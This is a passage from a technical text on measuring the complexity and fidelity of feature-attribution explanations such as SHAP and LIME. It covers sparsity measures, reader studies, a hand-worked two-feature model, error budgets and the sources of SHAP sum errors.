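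Counts can also be very sensitive to the threshold. For example, contributions of 8, 1, 1 and 0 make up 80%, 10%, 10% and 0% of the total. With a threshold of 10%, the count is 3 if a share only has to reach the threshold, but 1 if it has to exceed it. One remedy, included in a catalogue of explanation measures from the German research centre DFKI, is to compute the count at many thresholds and combine the results into a curve, which makes it harder to pick a flattering threshold.

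### Entropy, L1/L2 and effective complexity

A count gives a contribution of 8 points the same weight as a contribution of 1. Two common alternatives measure how concentrated the contributions are. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* uses the entropy of the shares,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i(x)|}{\sum_j |\phi_j(x)|},$$

which is 0 if one component has everything and $\ln m$ if all $m$ components are equal. The L1/L2 ratio divides the sum of the absolute contributions by the square root of the sum of their squares. It runs from 1 to $\sqrt{m}$, and lower values again mean more concentration.

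For contributions of 8, 1, 1 and 0, the entropy is $-0.8\ln 0.8 - 2 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.64$, and the ratio is $10/\sqrt{66} = 1.23$. Three equal contributions have the same count but much higher values on the other two measures:

| Contributions | Count | Entropy | L1/L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| Three equal | 3 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| 100 and twenty of 0.1 | 21 | 0.16 | 1.02 |

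The last two rows show that the measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. Which ranking is more useful depends on what the reader sees. If the applicant gets a letter with all 21 lines, the count measures how much she has to read. If a screen shows only the largest few contributions, concentration is more useful because it indicates how much of the sum is on the screen.

Doubling every contribution changes neither the entropy nor the ratio, so neither shows whether the total is right. Subhash and colleagues also note that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity.

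Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez introduced effective complexity to take interactions into account. Computing it requires ranking the features by the size of their contributions, then running the model again with the top $k$ held at their actual values and the rest varying as they do in the data. The effective complexity is the smallest $k$ for which the expected loss, compared with the original output, stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

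Suppose the model is $f = 8a + b + c$, where each feature is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. At $a = b = c = 1$, the output is 10 and the contributions are 8, 1 and 1. If only $a$ is held fixed, the output differs from 10 by an average absolute gap of 2, so with a tolerance of 3 the effective complexity is 1. If the three features instead contribute $10/3$ each, the average gap is 6.7 with one held fixed and 3.3 with two. Both exceed the tolerance, so the effective complexity is 3.

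Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *ProfileXAI*, computed a version of this measure for 100 cases from each of two medical datasets. On heart disease, which has 13 features, SHAP averaged 8.6 features and LIME 4.2. On thyroid cancer, which has 16, SHAP averaged 7.6 with a standard deviation of 7.7. For numbers between 0 and 16 with that average, the standard deviation can't be much more than 8, so most cases must need either almost no features or almost all of them. Explanation complexity is also an average and can hide the same kind of split, so the distribution of the counts is worth checking before quoting it.

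### Decision sparsity

A rejected loan applicant may care less about how many features affected her score than about how few would have changed the decision. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, call this decision sparsity and measure it with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). SEV compares the applicant with a typical reference case that gets the opposite decision. SEV− is the smallest number of the applicant's features that must change to the reference values to flip her decision. SEV+ starts from the reference case and is the smallest number of features that must change to the applicant's values to produce her decision.

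Take the applicant whose score is 640 + 20 − 45 − 30 = 585. Suppose the model is a GAM, the reference applicant scores 640 and the lender approves anyone with at least 600. Giving the first applicant the reference level of debt raises her score to 630, so SEV− is 1. Giving the reference applicant her level of debt lowers the reference score to 595, so SEV+ is also 1. If the cutoff were 635, no single change would be enough for her and SEV− would be 2, although the explanation would still have three components.

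SEV− and SEV+ can also differ for the same person. In the paper's example, an applicant rents her home, wants a loan of more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The reference applicant has a mortgage, wants $5,000 to $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. The larger loan alone makes the reference applicant high-risk, so SEV+ is 1. But the original applicant stays high-risk until two of her features change, so SEV− is 2.

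Sun and colleagues found that most trained classifiers have an average SEV below about 3 on real datasets, even when the model uses many more features overall. They also define a restricted version that leaves out features nobody can change, such as age. SEV is a useful addition to the count but can't replace it here, because it depends on the model, the input and the reference case, not on a sum of contributions. An explanation could therefore have a huge fidelity error without affecting SEV.

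### Older studies of readers

People often justify limiting explanations to a few components by citing a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who argued that working memory holds about seven items. The paper is weak support for a limit of seven components, because an applicant who has the explanation in a letter doesn't need to memorise it. Miller's items can also be whole chunks of information, so the limit depends on what counts as an item.

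Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested explanation size directly. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. Participants used written rules to answer questions about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens. Each extra line of rules added about a second to response time, although the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. People also found longer explanations harder to use, but neither length nor new concepts had a significant effect on accuracy. The team suspects this is partly because the instructions told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed.

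These explanations were rules rather than sums, so the timings don't apply to SHAP or LIME. But one unfamiliar concept slowed readers as much as five or six extra lines did, and a plain count would treat that concept as just one more item.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is closer to additive explanations because its experiments used linear models. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. The team chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions nearly always matched.

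People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. This is good evidence that having fewer features makes a model easier for people to simulate, but having fewer features didn't help them use the model well. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and couldn't see its coefficients, even though following the predictions more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

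Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and participants who could see its coefficients corrected the price less. The difference essentially disappeared when the team added a note that the layout was unusual, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

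*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of image concepts by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts, and accuracy was highest with at most 8. The study recommended a hard limit of 32. In *CoAX* (2026), simulated users' understanding improved as the number of attributes grew if they were shown signed contributions, but worsened if they were given no explanation. This suggests that fewer components may not always be better, a hypothesis that still needs to be tested on people.

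### The 2026 fraud-review audit

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the usual measures of explanation quality predict how explanations affect people who review risky cases. Most of the team work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

The team compared eight variants of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in features that the calculation treats as missing. One sets them to zero, another sets them to their average, and a "conditional" variant draws them from cases similar to the one under review. All eight are designed so that the contributions add up to the model's output, so fidelity error wouldn't help in choosing between them. They trained neural networks to produce the contributions for every variant, so that differences in software or speed wouldn't distort the comparison.

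The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of credit. For each case, the reviewer saw the model's risk score, the raw data, a bar chart of the four largest contributions and a few short written reasons. Some reviews had no explanation, as a control. The reviewer then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. Reviewers saw the variants in random order without knowing which was which, and the analysis adjusted for case difficulty and reviewer experience.

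No variant reliably improved accuracy. Compared with reviews without an explanation, the variants multiplied the odds of a correct decision by between 0.76 and 1.19, with standard errors of about 0.2. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, since the 95% interval for the best variant runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. The accuracy of the model's score mattered far more, and reviewers were much more likely to be wrong when the score was wrong.

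Confidence did go up, with all eight estimates above 1. The effects were clearest for the conditional variant (1.58), a counterfactual variant (1.55) and the variant that uses averages (1.49). The team warns that people who become more confident without becoming more accurate may rely on a model too much, a risk known as automation bias.

The team measured sparsity by the L1/L2 ratio and found a negative association between sparsity and confidence. The sign is easy to misread because a low ratio means a concentrated explanation. The team took the result to mean that people were less confident when the explanation was more concentrated, contrary to the common assumption that sparse explanations are easier to grasp. The averages for the eight variants give this only weak support. The least concentrated variant, the conditional one, produced the most confidence, but the next least concentrated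 produced the least. The result for clarity is more striking, because the most concentrated variant by a wide margin was also one of the three that reviewers found most confusing.

Lower confidence isn't necessarily a drawback here, since the extra confidence came with no extra accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show that lenders should prefer explanations that spread contributions over many features.

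The audit also can't show whether a low count helps. Every reviewer who got an explanation saw the top four bars, so the number of components on the screen never varied. The L1/L2 ratio covered all the features, up to 54 in the fraud data, and most of them had no bar. A spread-out explanation may have looked different to reviewers mainly because its four bars were more equal in length. The audit covered only models that score risk from tabular data, and the team notes that images and language may be different.

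### Correctness and familiar features

Shortening an explanation usually makes it less accurate, so it matters how much inaccuracy readers can tolerate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people graphs of a signal over time, with highlights meant to mark the part that a simulated AI had used to classify it. The highlights overlapped with the part actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's classifications.

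Predictions were worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Errors below some size may not harm readers, but highlight overlap is different from fidelity error, so the study doesn't show how much fidelity error, in points or probabilities, readers can tolerate. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well, and some of those described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their performance only when the highlights were fully correct, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on ratings alone.

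The choice of features can matter even when the count stays the same. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) built pairs of models with five features each. One model used the five most informative features. For the other, they took a slightly longer list of informative features and used the five that people found easiest to understand. When predicting whether someone smokes, choosing the easier features replaced two blood measurements with age and weight. Balanced accuracy was 75.4% with the most informative features and 75.5% with the easier ones.

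The team turned SHAP contributions into short texts and asked 60 people which text of each pair they understood better. Participants chose the text with the easier features about 65% of the time for the phone company's customer data and 72% for the smoking data. A separate group of 59 rated the texts one at a time, and the difference in their ratings was not significant. Side-by-side comparison is more sensitive, so the preference is probably real, but the team didn't test whether people understood the model any better.

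No well-supported limit yet exists for the number of components in a table-based explanation. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a review of explanations that use typical examples from tabular data, lists the effect of explanation size on people's performance and response time as a question researchers still need to test. A lender that wants a limit would do best to try several limits on its own applicants, keeping the model and units the same, and check what the applicants can work out from the letter.

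## Reading the two numbers together: a small model scored by hand

Adding components to an explanation usually lowers its fidelity error, so the two measures have to be read together. A model with two features is small enough to show how this works without a computer. Take

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with probability one half. There are only four possible inputs:

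| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $3x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

The four outputs average zero, so the base value is zero. An explanation with no components misses the outputs by 5, 1, 3 and 3, so its fidelity error is 3 and its complexity is 0.

Someone with only the outputs could still work out the three terms. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure. Averaging the output over $x_2$ leaves $3x_1$, the main effect of $x_1$, and averaging over $x_1$ leaves $x_2$, the main effect of $x_2$. Subtracting the overall average and both main effects from $f$ leaves the interaction, $x_1x_2$. For independent features, this is called functional ANOVA.

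### Five explanations

With two features, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of two changes in the expected output: the change from learning $x_1$ when $x_2$ is unknown, and the change when $x_2$ is already known. These are $3x_1$ and $3x_1 + x_1x_2$. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives $x_2$ and $x_2 + x_1x_2$, so

$$\phi_1(x) = 3x_1 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2, \qquad \phi_2(x) = x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2.$$

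Each feature gets its main effect and half of the interaction. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) explains that SHAP values break down into main effects and interactions in this way for larger models too. At the input (1, 1), the contributions are 3.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5. The totals are also exact at the other three inputs, so the error is 0. Neither contribution is ever zero, so the count is 2.

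The other four explanations are the larger Shapley value alone (always $\phi_1$), the two main effects, the single term $3x_1$, and all three terms with the interaction as its own component. The table gives the residual at each input, followed by the averages.

| Explanation | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | Fidelity error | Count | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
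| Larger Shapley value | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| $3x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $3x_1$ | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $3x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

It may seem odd that adding $x_2$ to $3x_1$ doesn't reduce the fidelity error. The reason is that $3x_1$ already has the lowest error that any sum of one-feature functions can reach. For every such sum $g$,

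$$g(1,1) - g(1,-1) - g(-1,1) + g(-1,-1) = 0,$$

because each one-feature function appears once with a plus and once with a minus for each of its values. For $f$, the same combination is $5 - 1 + 3 - 3 = 4$. The four residuals must therefore combine to 4, so their absolute values add up to at least 4 and average at least 1.

Shapley values get below that floor because each one can depend on both features. The contribution labelled $x_1$ is 3.5 at (1, 1) and 2.5 at (1, −1), although $x_1$ is the same at both points. This is why the larger Shapley value alone, which counts as one component, has a mean squared error of 1.25, when no function of $x_1$ alone can do better than 2.

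Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove a general version of this conflict, which they call the "impossible trinity". An explanation method can't always be interpretable, exact at every input and "consistent", meaning that it gives the same function for every input. The toy model is an example if only linear functions count as interpretable. The function $3x_1 + x_2$ is consistent but isn't exact at any input. The Shapley values are always exact, but written as weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ they are different at each of the four inputs. Allowing $x_1x_2$ as a component removes the conflict here, but readers then have to understand a third component. In the paper's tests of several methods on simple polynomials, all of them recovered the coefficients of linear ones, but SHAP and LIME failed on polynomials with products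 of two features.

### How the loss changes the ranking

Three of the explanations have a fidelity error of 1, and the squared errors separate them:

$$\frac{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2}{4} = 1.25, \qquad \frac{1+1+1+1}{4} = 1, \qquad \frac{2^2 + 2^2 + 0 + 0}{4} = 2.$$

The two main effects have the lowest mean squared error, followed by the larger Shapley value and then $3x_1$. The root-mean-square error, which Kůr and colleagues use, gives the same order, with values of 1, 1.12 and 1.41.

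Zhang and colleagues also report a third kind of error, the share of inputs at which the gap is at least 0.1. $3x_1$ has the lowest error of this kind, because its gap is that large on only half of the inputs, while the other two explanations have gaps that large on all of them. This reverses its order relative to $3x_1 + x_2$. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" when such a strict reversal is possible, and conclude that choosing between them is not a neutral measurement decision.

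The best error measure depends on how errors affect the person using the explanation. If the lender can tolerate small gaps in every applicant's explanation but has to deal with a complaint about each large one, squared error is sensible. If any visible mismatch leads to a complaint, the share of mismatched inputs is better. The mean absolute gap treats one miss of 2 points as equal to two misses of 1, which is a reasonable default when nobody knows what effect the errors will have.

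### A linear model fitted around each input

LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, and we can use the toy model to see how far such a fit is from $f(x)$. Each copy $z$ keeps each feature's value with probability $p$ and flips it otherwise. Koriche and colleagues use the same neighbourhood, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. We then fit a linear model with an intercept to the toy model's outputs by least squares.

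Define $u_i = z_ix_i$, which is +1 if feature $i$ kept its value and −1 if it flipped. Its mean is $t = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The linear model can reproduce $3z_1 + z_2$ exactly, so any error must come from $z_1z_2$, which equals $x_1x_2u_1u_2$. Now write

$$u_1u_2 = \big[\,t u_1 + t u_2 - t^2\,\big] + (u_1 - t)(u_2 - t).$$

The bracket is linear. The last product has mean zero, and because the features flip independently it is uncorrelated with $u_1$ and $u_2$. No other linear function can therefore reduce the squared error, which makes the bracket the best fit and the last product the leftover. At $x$ itself both features have kept their values, so $u_1 = u_2 = 1$ and the gap is

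$$|x_1x_2|\,(1-t)^2 = (1-t)^2.$$

This value is the same at all four inputs, so it is also the fidelity error. The neighbourhood error instead averages the absolute leftover over the altered copies, which gives $(1-t^2)^2$.

| $p$ | $t$ | Fidelity error | Neighbourhood error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

At $p = 0.5$, the copies cover all four inputs equally and the fit is $3z_1 + z_2$. A narrower neighbourhood brings the total closer to the model's output.

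The linear surrogate's contributions at $x$ are $3x_1 + t x_1x_2$ and $x_2 + t x_1x_2$, and its intercept is $-t^2x_1x_2$. At $p = 0.75$ the contributions equal the Shapley values, so the surrogate and SHAP differ only in the intercept. At (1, 1) the surrogate's intercept is −0.25, which makes its total 4.75 instead of 5. A linear surrogate can therefore have a worse fidelity error than SHAP while giving the reader the same two contributions.

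Setting that intercept to zero would anchor the explanation. The effect on the linear model's accuracy around $x$ again depends on the loss. The mean squared gap over the altered copies rises from 0.5625 to 0.625, but the mean absolute gap falls from 0.5625 to 0.5.

Larger models can have much larger gaps, because the same derivation applies to every pairwise interaction. Ten features form 45 pairs, so if each pair has a coefficient of 1 and all the features equal 1, the gap at $p = 0.9$ is $45 \times 0.04 = 1.8$. In the main experiments of Koriche and colleagues, $p$ is about 0.73, so an unrestricted least-squares fit would miss about 29% of the pairwise interactions' contribution to $f(x)$. LIME missed $f(x)$ in all 160 of their tasks, although its limit of five terms probably added to the gap.

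### Dominance and budgets

One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the toy model, the two Shapley values dominate $3x_1 + x_2$, which has the same count and a higher error, and the three-term sum, which has the same error and a higher count. The single term $3x_1$ also dominates $3x_1 + x_2$. No explanation dominates the Shapley values (error 0, count 2), the two one-component explanations (error 1, count 1) or the base value alone (error 3, count 0). Choosing among these means deciding how much more error to accept for a shorter explanation.

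A dominated explanation can still be the most useful one. At (1, 1), the three-term sum is 3 + 1 + 1. To find the output after $x_2$ flips, a reader can change the sign of the last two terms and get 1, which is correct. Doing the same with the Shapley values gives 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, which is wrong. Dominance also means little without agreement on which components are allowed, since a single component defined as $f(x)$ would beat every explanation in the table.

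With many candidate explanations, it helps to plot the lowest error achievable with at most $k$ components against $k$. If the only allowed components are the model's three terms, the lowest errors are:

| Budget $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity error | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The curve can never rise, because an explanation that fits a budget of two also fits a budget of three. It can stay flat, as the fidelity error stays flat between one and two terms here, so the second term is worth including only if squared error matters. Allowing Shapley values as components would change the fidelity errors to 3, 1 and 0.

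An alternative to a budget is to combine the measures into one score, such as error plus $\lambda$ times count, similar to LIME's original objective. For the toy model, the Shapley values have the lowest score if $\lambda$ is below 1, the one-component explanations if it is between 1 and 2, and the base value alone if it is above 2. But $\lambda$ is in units of output per component, so changing the output's units can change which explanation scores lowest. If $f$ is in dollars and $\lambda = 1.5$, a one-component explanation has the lowest score, but if the outputs are converted to cents and $\lambda$ stays at 1.5, the Shapley values do.

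The other problem is that a weighted sum can never select some undominated explanations. Suppose the lowest errors with one, two and three components are 10, 9 and 0. The two-component explanation beats the one-component explanation only if $\lambda$ is below 1, and beats the three-component explanation only if $\lambda$ is above 9. No value of $\lambda$ selects it, even though it is the best choice for a lender whose letter has room for two lines. A budget of $k = 2$ does select it, and a budget is easier to explain to the people who have to set it.

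*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* defines an explanation using both a budget and a limit on the error. Suppose the budget is two terms, and the error may be at most 0.5 above the lowest error possible with all three of the toy model's terms. No explanation qualifies, because the lowest possible error is 0 with three terms and 1 with two. Returning no explanation seems better than sending an applicant a short one that is badly wrong.

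Comparisons without a common budget can mislead. In the experiments of Koriche and colleagues, the method MAPLE fits local linear models with no limit on the number of terms. On a cancer-drug dataset, its squared neighbourhood error was 0.008 with an average of 598 terms, against 0.018 for the best anchored explanation with five. LIME, which like MAPLE doesn't have to match $f(x)$, reached 0.009 with five terms, so MAPLE's extra terms lowered the error by only about 0.001. Budgets also need a common counting rule. Koriche and colleagues count the intercept as a term, so their limit of five can mean four features.

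The same problem affects the headline result of Zhang and colleagues, an error 31.8 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients. They divided each image into 16 regions, so Integrated Gradients has 16 contributions. Their own method can also use products of regions, and single regions and pairs alone give 136 possible terms. It also fits nine separate functions to different parts of the neighbourhood. The penalty in the fitting procedure probably removes many terms, but a large part of the improvement may still come from having more components.

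Finding the true curve is difficult for large models because the number of possible sets of $k$ components grows quickly. Koriche and colleagues gave an exact solver two minutes per explanation. It proved its five-term answer optimal for every input from datasets with up to 69 binary features, but for only 2 of 60 inputs from datasets with 149 or more. On one dataset with 644 features, it could only bound the lowest average squared error between 0.077 and 0.124. A published curve for a large model usually shows what one search procedure found, so better explanations of the same length may exist.

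### The 2026 curves for multi-label classifiers

*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) gives an example of such curves for classifiers that can give one input several labels, such as several topics for one email. White's method, FLEX, builds a linear score for each label. It takes the average features of the inputs the classifier gave that label, subtracts the average features of the other inputs, and adjusts the difference for how the features vary together. This produces a list of weights, and keeping the $k$ largest gives an explanation limited to $k$ features per label.

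White compared FLEX with separate decision trees for each label and with separate lasso regressions, linear models with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The five datasets covered genes, proteins, music, images and emails. White measured fidelity by AUC, which here is the probability that the explanation gives a higher score to an input the classifier assigned the label than to one it didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

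FLEX's curve rose with $k$ on every dataset. With all the features, it reached 0.964 for the yeast genes, 0.969 for music, 0.984 for images and 0.995 for emails. The trees peaked early and then got worse. Their AUC fell from 0.858 with about 3 features to 0.764 with about 20 on the music data, and from 0.828 with about 6 to 0.741 with about 50 on the yeast data. The lasso was erratic at small budgets. White concludes that users of FLEX don't need to worry about choosing the budget.

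The curves don't support that conclusion, because White measured the methods differently. White scored FLEX on the same inputs it was fitted to, but fitted the trees and the lasso to one half of the data and scored them on the other. White states this openly, but it could explain much of the contrast. White attributes the trees' decline to overfitting, which scoring on the fitted inputs would hide. If the trees had been scored like FLEX, their curves would probably have kept rising too. FLEX could also easily have overfitted, because the email data has 1,001 features and the average label applies to only 64 emails.

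Even if the trees' decline is real, it matters less than the plot suggests. A budget is an upper limit, so someone allowed 20 features can still use the 3-feature tree, as long as they have held-out data to find the peak. The budgets also aren't quite the same across methods, because $k$ applies to every label for FLEX but is an average over labels for the others. With those other methods, some labels may use many more features than the plot shows.

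With five or fewer features, the methods performed broadly similarly, even though FLEX had the easier test. On the protein data, trees reached at least 0.993 with a single feature. These results give little reason to prefer FLEX for explanations short enough to put in a letter.

AUC also can't replace fidelity error, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the toy model outputs yes whenever $f(x)$ is above zero. Then $3x_1$ has a perfect AUC of 1, although its fidelity error is 1. White's other results also show that an explanation can have a high AUC and still assign many wrong labels. When FLEX explained a random forest on the protein data, its AUC was 0.981, but the forest had not assigned about 64% of the labels that FLEX did.

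## Scoring SHAP explanations

If the contributions are computed exactly, SHAP's fidelity error is zero for every model. This follows from the formula for the contributions, so the zero error doesn't indicate how well SHAP suits a particular model.

The formula needs a value function, $v(S)$, which is the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Let $F$ be the set of all $m$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

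$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the expected output from learning feature $i$ when the features in $S$ are already known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average of this change over all orderings of the features.

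Most models can't run with features missing, so "absent" needs a definition. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* defines $v(S)$ as the average output over inputs that share $x$'s values for the features in $S$. This conditional average is hard to estimate from data, as Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, point out, so most software uses a marginal average instead:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n} f\big(x_S,\; b^{(h)}_{\bar S}\big).$$

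The software takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest, $\bar S$, from a background row $b^{(h)}$, then averages the model's outputs over all $n$ background rows. Under either definition, $v(F) = f(x)$ because no features are missing, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the average output, which is the base value.

Suppose the lender's model uses only income and debt, and for one applicant $v(\varnothing) = 640$, $v(\{\text{income}\}) = 630$, $v(\{\text{debt}\}) = 615$ and $v(F) = 585$. If income comes first, it contributes −10 and debt −45. If debt comes first, it contributes −25 and income −30. The averages are −20 for income and −35 for debt.

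Both orders add up to −55, because each change starts where the previous one ended. The same is true for any number of features, and averaging over the orders leaves the total unchanged. This gives the efficiency property:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_i(x) = v(F) - v(\varnothing) = f(x) - \phi_0.$$

*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) proves it another way, by counting how often each set appears in the formula with a plus sign and with a minus sign. Neither proof assumes anything about $f$, so the residual is zero for a linear model, a forest or a neural network, apart from rounding error.

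### KernelSHAP and the sum constraint

The formula needs $v(S)$ for all $2^m$ sets, which is over a million for 20 features. Linear models and decision trees have faster exact methods. For other models, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced KernelSHAP, which turns the problem into a weighted regression. It chooses the contributions that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|S|}\,|S|\,(m-|S|)}\,\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2.$$

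Each set is one data point, and the fraction is its weight. Sets with very few or nearly all of the features get the most weight. With 12 features, a set of one feature gets about 250 times the weight of a set of six.

The denominator is zero for the empty set and the full set, so their weights are infinite and the fit must be exact at both. The empty set fixes the base value $\phi_0$ at $v(\varnothing)$, and the full set requires $\phi_0$ and the contributions to add up to $f(x)$. Software can avoid the infinite weights by setting $\phi_0$ directly and computing the last contribution by subtracting $\phi_0$ and the other contributions from $f(x)$.

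In the two-feature example, the two one-feature sets have equal weights. KernelSHAP therefore minimises

$$(-10 - \phi_{\text{income}})^2 + (-25 - \phi_{\text{debt}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_{\text{income}} + \phi_{\text{debt}} = -55.$$

The solution is −20 and −35, the same as the Shapley values.

For larger models, KernelSHAP saves time by using only some of the sets. If it used only the income set here, it would match that set exactly by assigning −10 to income, which would leave −45 for debt. Each contribution would be wrong by 10 points, but the total would still be exact. A fidelity error of zero is therefore no evidence that KernelSHAP used enough sets. Running it again with a different random seed and comparing the contributions is a much better test.

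The SHAP library's documentation gives a default of $2m + 2{,}048$ model evaluations per explanation, each averaged over the background. That covers every feature set when the model has up to 11 features, but only about half of the sets when it has 12 and 0.2% when it has 20. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) reports that the library uses every set of a given size, instead of sampling, when the number of evaluations allows it. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features.

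### Where a positive error comes from

A positive fidelity error for SHAP has a cause outside the Shapley formula, and anyone who reports the error should name that cause. The most common is probably that the explanation omits some contributions. The applicant who scored 585 had contributions of +20 for income, −45 for debt and −30 for credit history. The baseline plus only the two largest contributions is 565, which is 20 below the score. If including the omitted contributions removes the error, the omission was the only cause.

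Some estimators don't force the contributions to add up as they should. Shapley sampling, an older method than KernelSHAP, estimates each feature's contribution separately from a random sample of orderings, so the errors may not cancel. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) notes that this is often overlooked in papers. Gaps from sampling change with the random seed and shrink as the sample grows, roughly halving when the sample size quadruples. The paper corrects its own estimates so that they add up, with larger corrections for the noisier ones, and says the SHAP library's sampling method does something similar.

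Learned approximations can also produce contributions that don't add up to the required total. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a neural network to produce all the contributions at once, which is much faster than running a new regression for every input. The network leaves the same gap between the sum and the required total every time it runs on the same input, so repeating the calculation doesn't help. FastSHAP therefore splits the gap equally among the features and adds each share back.

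Suppose the network gives the applicant +18, −40 and −27, which add up to −49 instead of −55. The correction subtracts 2 from each and gives +16, −42 and −29. The paper proves that this step always brings the contributions as a whole closer to the true Shapley values. Here the sum of squared errors falls from 38 to 26, although the error in income's contribution grows from 2 points to 4.

After the correction the fidelity error is zero, but all three contributions are still wrong. Measuring the gap before the correction shows some of the network's error, but misses cases where the contributions are wrong and still add up to the right sum. Comparing the network's contributions with those from a long KernelSHAP run on a few hundred inputs is more informative. The networks in the fraud-review audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had the sum built in, so evaluating them also required this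 kind of comparison.

The contributions may also be on a different scale from the prediction. KernelSHAP's contributions add up on the scale of the model function's output, unless the user chooses the library's `logit` option, which converts probabilities to log-odds. Comparing the total with both $f(x)$ and $\ln\big(f(x)/(1-f(x))\big)$ shows which scale it is on.

The `logit` option also changes the base value to the log-odds of the average background probability. An explainer that works directly on a model's log-odds uses the average of the background log-odds instead. Each base value is correct with its own contributions, but using it with the other set of contributions shifts every residual by a constant.

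A base value from a different background set has the same effect. This can happen by accident because the library sometimes uses only a sample of the background rows it receives, so a user who averages the model's output over all the rows gets a different number. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a message, added in version 0.52.0 in May 2026, that notifies users when this sampling happens. To find the error, a user can average the model's output over the rows the explainer kept and compare the result with its stored base value.

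Bugs can also cause gaps. According to the same notes, version 0.47.0 fixed `logit` errors in KernelSHAP, and version 0.52.0 fixed constant offsets in some multi-class explanations computed on graphics cards. A report of SHAP's fidelity error should therefore give the library version.

### Why the count is high, and what the default setting does to it

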